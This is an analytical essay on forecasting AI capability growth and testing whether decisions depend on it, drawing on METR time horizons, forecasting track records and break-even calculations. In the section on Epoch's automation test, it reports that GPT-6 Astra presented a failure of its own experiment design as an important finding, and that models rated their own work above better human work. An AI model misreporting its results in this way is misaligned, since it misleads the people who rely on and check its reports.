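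Data limits are likely to affect some kinds of work much more than others. A model can generate its own practice material when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. This is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to show, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's update had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. A forecast that projects a single line for "AI capability" would hide this difference between kinds of work.

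### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback could instead speed up progress, because better models help researchers build the next ones sooner. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The interval for that estimate is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

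Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

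A public test from July gave less impressive results. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. This is only weak evidence against the figure for Anthropic, because gains are hard to find in a heavily optimised program and stronger models have come out since.

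For a projection, the useful question is how much feedback would change the dates. Starting from 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the answer depends on how far ahead the analyst is looking:

| Each doubling takes | Months to 160 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the one before | 8.5 | 17 |
| The same time | 9 | 22 |
| 10% more time than the one before | 10 | 29 |

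Which row is right matters for a plan for 2029 but hardly affects one for next summer. METR (2026) gives a more extreme example in a note on the limits of its method. In a timeline model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the assumption about how doublings speed up moves the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

The horizon also becomes harder to interpret as it grows. Two thousand hours is about a year of work, and people seldom work alone for a year. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no exchanges with a manager or colleagues, so METR says there is no right answer about what a model with a horizon of several years could do.

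### METR's tasks and ordinary work

METR's critics mostly accept that its trend line has gone up, but they doubt that it describes the work people care about. Witkin objects that the tasks rarely punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and that the human completion times come from a small, biased group of testers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that success half the time is a low bar when reliability is the main weakness of these models. Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, and doubts that this progress shows how far larger models alone could go.

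Naam compares the chart with data from inside AI companies. After an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks, agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

A gap of that size would matter less if it stayed constant. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by 19 months at the faster rate or 37 at the slower one. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October.

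OpenAI reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents still failed many short tasks even as they got much better at long ones.

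Two points are very few for fitting such a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work. Still, both sides could be right, since growth on real research seems to be fast at 50% success and slow at 80%. Averages also hide large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

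METR concedes much of this. In its note, it says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, that some work needs a success rate above 98% before it's worth automating, and that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a system's horizon. It defends the long-run slope. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in the human times barely affect the slope.

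That defence is convincing for the trend since 2019 but less so for the recent acceleration. METR accepts in its note that a systematic error in the estimated times of its longest tasks could distort its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025. The seven-month doubling time is therefore more reliable as a description of the past than as a basis for projection, and evidence from other measures suggests that it is now too long.

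### Seven systems and one main source

Many forecasts rely on the same few measurements. Costa collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon.

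An analyst who wants to know how a chip shortage would affect time horizons therefore has only seven data points, all from closed models. Those models also differ in their algorithms, data and set-ups, so a line fitted to them can't isolate the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using benchmark scores, which exist for many open models, but they then have to convert the scores back to hours, and that conversion is uncertain.

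Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa chose the systems by hand, so the percentage doesn't describe the whole field, and it partly reflects how much more METR publishes than others do. But those 52 results share tasks, human completion times and a statistical model. If METR has misjudged how long its hardest tasks take people, many of the results will be wrong in the same direction, and adding more AI models to the chart won't reveal the error.

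## Checking projections against the forecasting record

A trend line gives one central projection, but an analyst also has to decide how far above and below it to place the other growth paths. Earlier forecasts help because they show how far off similar projections have been. The record for AI is short, and in it some forecasts overestimated progress while others underestimated it.

### One year ahead

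Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the answers of 421 forecasters with the outcomes. These forecasters weren't typical of the public, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

The questions used different units, so it helps to divide the growth that happened by the growth people expected. This pace ratio is 1 if the forecast was right, above 1 if progress was faster and below 1 if it was slower. For percentages, growth means the change in the logarithm of the odds, and for revenue it means the change in the logarithm of the amount. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, forecasters expected the odds of success to rise 3.03-fold. They rose 8.46-fold, so the pace ratio is

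log 8.46 / log 3.03 = 1.93.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.69 |
| FrontierMath (the three original tiers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.01 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, in points) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.37 |
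| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.93 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.22 |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, except on Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. Judging by the few dozen people who explained their answers, some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking.

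The FrontierMath forecasts were accurate partly because of when they were made. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that about two thirds of forecasters answered after the announcement. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the starting score to 71.7%. Measuring progress from that score lowers the pace ratio from 0.69 to 0.48.

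An outdated baseline also explains about half of the error in the revenue forecast. The $4.7 billion baseline included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the three-company total was probably closer to $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth from $6.4 billion was about 4.8-fold.

Earlier one- and two-year forecasts were less accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, far exceeded most predictions. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, were still too low.

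Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 settled questions about AI from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Projections therefore need to allow for low growth as much as for high growth.

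### Several years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that models later reached on the MATH benchmark, and experts gave it 21.4%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

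Some forecasts in the same tournament were much too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

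Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to start from a trend line, although the Institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

Over longer periods, one wrong growth rate can ruin an otherwise good forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated that developers would have enough computation by the 2050s to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a later check of the report's inputs. The important input was effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The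 report predicted it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

Most of the error came from algorithms, where Cotra assumed a gain of 30% a year and the measured gain was 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, and Cotra assumed progress would be slower than that. Cotra acknowledged that this part of the report had received the least research.

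The pace ratio is log 10.7 / log 3.6, or 1.85, which is no worse than the one-year miss on Cybench, but the error had decades to build up. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A 2023 version of the model with the updated growth figures moves the projected date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. AGI hasn't arrived, so we can score only the model's inputs so far, not either date.

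Cotra varied some assumptions, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its critics, attributed this to fixing the values of important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Using a range for algorithmic efficiency would have helped more than making the other inputs more precise.

Forecasts about major mathematical results were even further off. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) had reported a 60% chance of AI solving one, or helping substantially,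 by 2040. A single early success doesn't prove that 60% was a bad estimate, but Todd's own estimate of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 looks very low.

### AI 2027 and its two curves

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group's own follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. For instance, the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

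For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the group gives two ratios, 1.04 and 0.66, from the same measurements. It got 0.66 by comparing them with the curve in its original published graph, which contained an error. It got 1.04 by comparing them with a central run of its April 2025 model that reaches superhuman coding in March 2027, as the scenario does. Supporters and critics could each cite the figure that suits them. A forecaster can prevent this by publishing the numbers behind a curve before any results come in.

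The 65% figure also depends on averaging by category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The group reasonably prefers the lower figure because its main uncertainty is what a given amount of computation will achieve. Todd also points out that the scenario describes the single most likely path, which its writers placed earlier than their median forecast. Their forecast therefore implied that a pace below 1 was more likely than not.

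One year's grades can quickly lose their relevance. AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate. By October 2026, Todd put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Cotra published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's updated forecasts from April and May. Most of the forecast questions close on 31 December, but several results are already clear.

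| Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath | 94% by September |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cotra | Time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra | 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Cotra | Revenue of $110 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $100 billion by July |
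| Expert panel | Time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The panel's forecast for December started from a best measured horizon of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed on 11 May, METR added a much stronger model, which left the forecast nearly out of date.

Todd blames two habits for the low forecasts of 2025. Forecasters split the difference between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. They also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

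Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon looks much closer so far than its later revision. In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Based on that single noisy result, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and suggested over 100 hours by December. The best public models were at 27 hours in November, though METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison isn't perfect.

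Other forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when three groups expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that even 2028 may be too late.

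### Driverless cars, radiologists and other early calls

Driverless cars are a good reason not to raise every forecast on the basis of benchmark results alone. In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent expected that his baby daughter would never need to learn to drive. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) records the $500 bet that followed. Timothy B. Lee bet that on her 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a licence still couldn't legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived.

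Lee won the bet in March 2026, although driverless taxis were by then an ordinary business in some places. Brooks (2026) counts five major American cities where Waymo, the largest operator, ran a service in 2025. But Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents. Although Avent correctly predicted that the technology would work, he misjudged how soon it would work everywhere. He would have won a bet on "driverless taxis in several cities".

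*Self driving car bets* disputes the popular story that everyone was wildly overoptimistic about self-driving cars. It argues that most experts thought the technology was unlikely to be ready by 2023, and that the better lesson is to keep wide error bars on forecasts of technical progress over seven years.

Public predictions by famous people have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August 2026 and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

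Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible, because a forecast still counts as a miss if the event happens four months late. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own one-year forecasts since 2018, and likewise attributes the misses more to timing than to direction.

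Forecasts of social effects don't err in any consistent direction. People in the 2025 survey greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Naam estimates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, even though measured time horizons stayed fairly close to one of its curves. Adoption depends on regulators, budgets and customers as well as on what a model can do, and these can all change at different speeds.

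### What a few related questions can't show

The five benchmarks in the 2025 survey aren't five independent tests, because the same new models raised all the scores. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With five results and a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), that is about 1.5. A different year, without the arrival of reasoning models, might have produced five overestimates.

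A good short-term record is also little reason to trust a forecaster's long-term projections. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

An analyst also can't simply copy the range that forecasters gave at the time. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions and argued, before anyone could grade them, that people were probably overconfident. Disagreement alone can reveal overconfidence, because if 40% of people give ranges entirely above those of another 40%, at least 40% must be wrong. But experts can do much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which the only outcome outside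 the experts' 90% intervals was that AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

### From past errors to a range

A safer method is to apply old pace ratios to the new forecast. Take the benchmark from the previous section that rose from 5% to 20% in a year, with a logistic projection of 54% for the next. Its odds should grow 4.75-fold. The lowest and highest ratios among the five benchmarks in the survey were 0.69 and 1.93, which gives

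- 0.25 × 4.75^0.69 = 0.73, which is a score of 42%
- 0.25 × 4.75^1.93 = 5.06, which is a score of 83%

The range for next year is then 42% to 83%, which is too narrow for most purposes. If n past errors and the new one are equally likely to rank in any order, the new one falls between the lowest and highest past errors with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With five past errors that probability is 67%, and reaching 90% takes 19 past errors. If the errors share a cause, the true coverage is even lower.

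To get a range of dates, the analyst divides the expected wait by each ratio. The steady projection in the previous section had the time horizon reaching 160 hours in about 9 months and 2,000 hours in about 22 months. Dividing these waits by 1.93 and 0.69 gives ranges of 5 to 13 months and 12 to 32 months. The error belongs in the growth rate, where it builds up every year, as it did in *Biological Anchors*. Adding a fixed margin to the final figure would make distant dates look far too certain.

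This method would still have failed on the Remote Labor Index. Even a pace ratio of 1.93 would have raised the logistic projection for November 2026 to only 7.6%, while the actual score of 41.3% corresponds to a pace ratio of more than 8. An important analysis therefore needs a separate growth path for a sudden jump, especially when the starting score is low and the trend is based on two measurements.

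A projection also needs a path with no growth, since a forecast of no change beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. For social effects, the pace ratios of 0.22 for public concern and 1.52 for revenue come from only two questions, so the projected range should be at least that wide. It is often better to forecast each condition for an outcome separately. For the ride to Philadelphia, the conditions would have been a car that can handle freeways, legal permission in every state on the route, and a company willing to offer the trip.

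## Testing whether a conclusion depends on assumed growth

After building a range around the trend, a path with a sudden jump and a path with no growth, an analyst can check whether a conclusion holds on all of them. The check has four steps: finding the growth assumption, working out the capability level at which the conclusion would flip, comparing the options on every path, and checking that a higher score would produce the expected effect.

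### Finding the growth assumption

Few analyses state their growth assumption openly. It often sits in an input that came from another study, as in a well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity. The economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, used a version of Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

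*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, traces the share of tasks to two earlier studies. One, from 2023, estimated that about 20% of tasks were "exposed", meaning that a language model or software built on one could halve the time they take without lowering quality. The other, on computer vision, suggested that about 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating. Multiplying these shares gives 4.6% of tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, productivity rises by about 0.66% over ten years.

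This calculation doesn't allow for better models. The ten years give companies time to adopt AI, but the exposure estimate and the savings describe tools from around 2023. Fairly small changes to these inputs alter the conclusion. Suppose someone cites the paper to argue that AI will add less than 2% to productivity in a decade. That claim fails once AI affects 14% of tasks with a 14% saving, or 7% of tasks with a 30% saving.

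The formula hasn't gone out of date, and anyone can put new inputs into it. The estimate may also turn out to be about right for tools of GPT-4's generation. But new inputs wouldn't answer the objection in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out the most important channels.

At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) extends a trend to 2030. It argues that advanced AI poses greater social, environmental and existential risks when developed in an economy organised around growth. Its remedies come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, and include a job guarantee, shorter working hours and caps on resource use.

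Their chart uses METR's time horizon at 80% success to project that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They fitted the line to 10 of METR's 32 models, the ones with "gpt" in their names. Four of the ten are versions of GPT-4, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 are missing because their names don't contain "gpt". This is an odd way to choose models, but it made little difference to the doubling time, which is about 7 months on the chart's line and 6.8 months (interval 6.0 to 7.8) on a line through all 32.

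The chart measures task length, so "200 times as capable" means able to do tasks 200 times as long. GPT-5's horizon at 50% success was 3.6 hours on METR's newer tasks, and 200 times that is about 710 hours. If the best models' 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach that length in spring 2028, so the projection may well be too low for task length. But Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, so the chart doesn't show how much more capable AI will be in general.

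An analyst can test how much an argument depends on AI continuing to improve by removing the projection and checking which recommendations still hold. O'Neill and colleagues want a cap on resource use because they expect efficiency gains to lead to more production. If they are right, the case for a cap holds even if AI stops improving, and the projected improvement only makes it more urgent. The case for a job guarantee as a response to AI does depend on continued improvement, because the guarantee is meant for a future in which AI replaces workers on a large scale. Their call for a new economics of AGI depends on it too.

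### Five futures in one chart

O'Neill and colleagues also compare five scenarios for the world economy, which they built from work by Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, the economists Korinek and Suh, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Compounding the growth rates from the end of 2025 gives these results for 2035 (on the historical trend, the multiple would be 1.23):

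| Scenario | AI in this scenario | World output per person in 2035, as a multiple of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modest growth | Recent tools, with small savings | 1.24 |
| Widespread adoption | Recent tools, in general use | 1.31 |
| Baseline AGI | Full automation of work over 20 years | About 1.8 |
| Intelligence explosion | AI that speeds up its own development | 9.6 |
| Human extinction | Superintelligence by 2031 | 0 |

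A set like this is much better than a single line because it shows that the argument is mostly about what AI will be able to do. O'Neill and colleagues similarly explain that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI.

The scenarios vary AI capability and adoption speed together. In the low ones, AI stays weak and companies adopt it slowly, and in the high ones, AI becomes very powerful and transforms the economy quickly. In none of them does AI become very powerful while the economy takes decades to absorb it, although many economists would probably consider that quite likely. An analyst could fill the gap by choosing capability paths and adoption speeds separately and then combining them.

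The policies also need to be tested against each scenario. The paper's policy roadmap matches each remedy to a problem, such as inequality or job losses, but not to the five scenarios. The reader therefore has to work out that a job guarantee would be little needed in the modest scenario and may be far too small a response to the intelligence explosion.

### Break-even capability

Break-even capability is the level of performance at which an analysis's conclusion would change to its opposite. An analyst who knows this level can ask whether AI will pass it before a certain date, which is more specific than asking whether AI will keep improving.

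Suppose a company pays a person $100 to do a task (all the figures in this example are invented). An AI attempt costs $5, and checking the result costs $50. If the attempt fails the check, the person does the task for the usual $100. When the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

5 + 50 + 100 × (1 − p) = 155 − 100p.

This is below $100 when p is above 55%. More generally, using AI saves money when its success rate exceeds the combined cost of an attempt and a check, divided by the cost of the person.

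The AI's success rate is now 20%, up from 5% a year ago, as in the earlier example of straight-line and logistic projections. The logistic path passes 55% after about 12 months and the straight line after 28. On a plateau at 20%, AI never pays. The cost of checking matters as much as the choice of path:

| Cost of a check | Break-even success rate | Logistic path | Straight line | Plateau at 20% |
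| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 15% | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| $20 | 25% | 2 months | 4 months | Never |
| $50 | 55% | 12 months | 28 months | Never |
| $80 | 85% | 24 months | 52 months | Never |

Some decisions don't depend on the growth path. With $10 checks, the company should use AI today even if no better model ever appears. With $50 checks, it shouldn't hand over the work this month on any path. A decision about the next three years does depend on the path, because AI passes the break-even point within that time on two paths but not on the plateau, so a forecast is worth making. Applying the pace ratios from the forecasting record to the logistic path puts the break-even point between 6 and 18 months away, which is precise enough for a five-year plan but not for next year's budget.

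The break-even can also be very low. If a hacker pays $5 for an attempt, sees immediately whether it worked and gains $5,000 from a success, using AI breaks even at a success rate of 0.1%. A study showing that the AI fails 98% of the time would therefore alarm the hacker's targets, even though it would reassure the company with the $50 checks.

Real forecasts can use a threshold in the same way. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho counts a task as completed only if the result is good enough to use in practice. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The AI moved part of it to one site and botched the footnotes. Ho gave a 10% chance that AI would complete the whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. These forecasts are easier to plan around than a forecast of a benchmark score, and it will be fairly obvious whether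 they were right.

### Comparing options on every path

If the break-even alone doesn't settle a decision, the analyst can compare how each option would turn out on each path. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision making. It was designed for problems such as climate policy, where experts can't agree on the odds. The analyst tests each available option in many possible futures to find those in which it does badly, then tries to design a new option that avoids those failures.

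Regret is a common measure of how much more an option costs than the best option on the same path. Suppose the company above needs 1,000 tasks a year for three years. It could sign a three-year contract with people at $90 a task, use AI from the first day, or pay people $100 a task without a commitment and switch to AI once it passes the break-even. A fourth option is a series of one-year contracts with people at $95 a task. At each renewal, the company would measure the AI's success rate and switch if it is above 60%, the break-even at that price.

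The total costs over three years, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Option | Plateau at 20% | Straight line | Logistic path | Jump to 85% after six months | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-year contract | 270 | 270 | 270 | 270 | 45 |
| AI from the first day | 405 | 338 | 266 | 243 | 135 |
| No commitment, then AI | 300 | 297 | 247 | 225 | 30 |
| One-year contracts | 285 | 285 | 253 | 235 | 15 |

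The one-year contracts aren't the cheapest option on any path, but they always cost at most $15,000 more than the cheapest. The company can choose them without deciding which path is most likely.

If the company does have a view on the odds, it can use the table to choose a contract. Compared with the one-year contracts, the three-year contract saves $15,000 on the two slow paths, but costs an extra $17,000 on the logistic path or $35,000 after a jump. It is cheaper on average only if the company thinks the chance of slow progress is above 53%, if the fast path would be logistic, or above 70%, if it would be a jump. Judging whether the chance is that high is much easier than predicting the exact date on which AI will reach 55%.

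The conclusion should include these conditions: "The three-year contract is cheapest if the AI's success rate stays at 20% or rises by 15 points a year. If progress is faster, one-year contracts are cheaper." A reader who later learns that the success rate has reached 70% can then see which half of the advice applies. "The company should rely on people for three years" would be too strong because it leaves the conditions out.

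RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and warns against optimising around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have severe consequences. The report also recommends conditional forecasts. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

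RAND would also time each decision according to its subject. Security measures should respond to what models can do, and help for workers can respond to what happens in the labour market, while investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about AI timelines. Waiting for changes in the labour market seems sensible for help that a government can deliver quickly. But if retraining takes three years to organise, waiting for visible job losses may be too slow.

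The report also suggests that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. In the invented case, whether this holds depends on the kind of preparation. Using AI from the first day, which looks like preparation for rapid progress, costs $135,000 more than the best option on the plateau path. Measuring the success rate before each renewal costs little and is useful on every path.

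### From a score to an effect

So far the company has assumed that its own success rate equals the benchmark score. This is often false, and the mistake can reverse the result of a break-even calculation.

Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it uses for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading lists. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those outputs, so the success rate to use in the invented example's formula is zero. Using 65%, which is the share of requirements met, would wrongly put AI above the 55% break-even.

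The failures weren't always easy to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a tight limit on how much text the tested models could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Hong and colleagues also note that the models may have been passing the easier items. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

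But partly acceptable work can still save money if a person can repair it cheaply. In the invented example, if repairing a failed attempt costs $40 instead of $100, the total is $5 + $50 + $40 = $95 even when every attempt fails, so AI already saves money. If repairs cost $60, AI saves money when the success rate is above 25%. To judge the 65%, Epoch would need to know how long its staff take to repair the work, which it can't learn from a grading list.

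In the November round, which Hong describes, models again fell short of the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a problem for a company hoping to replace its $50 checks with a $5 check by another model.

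An effect can also appear suddenly after a long period with no visible change. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Scores on the other tasks could rise without visibly changing how many people Epoch needs, until several tasks reach that standard at about the same time.

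Reliability is a separate problem. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions about text and images, such as naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. It tests whether a model answers correctly every time, including when the question changes slightly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time.

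Which of these rates to use depends on what a failure costs. If the company can correct each mistake separately, the single-try rate gives the right average cost. If one mistake ruins a whole batch, the company needs the consistent rate. The break-even rate is much higher if nobody checks the work. When an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, unchecked AI work costs 5 + 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars, where p is the success rate, so it is cheaper than paying a person only if p is above 90.5%.

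Even reliable AI has no effect on a company that doesn't use it. RAND's report describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines. These dates shouldn't be taken too literally, since the wording of a question alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. But a 69-year gap is hard to explain by wording alone, and many of the researchers evidently expected deployment to take a long time.

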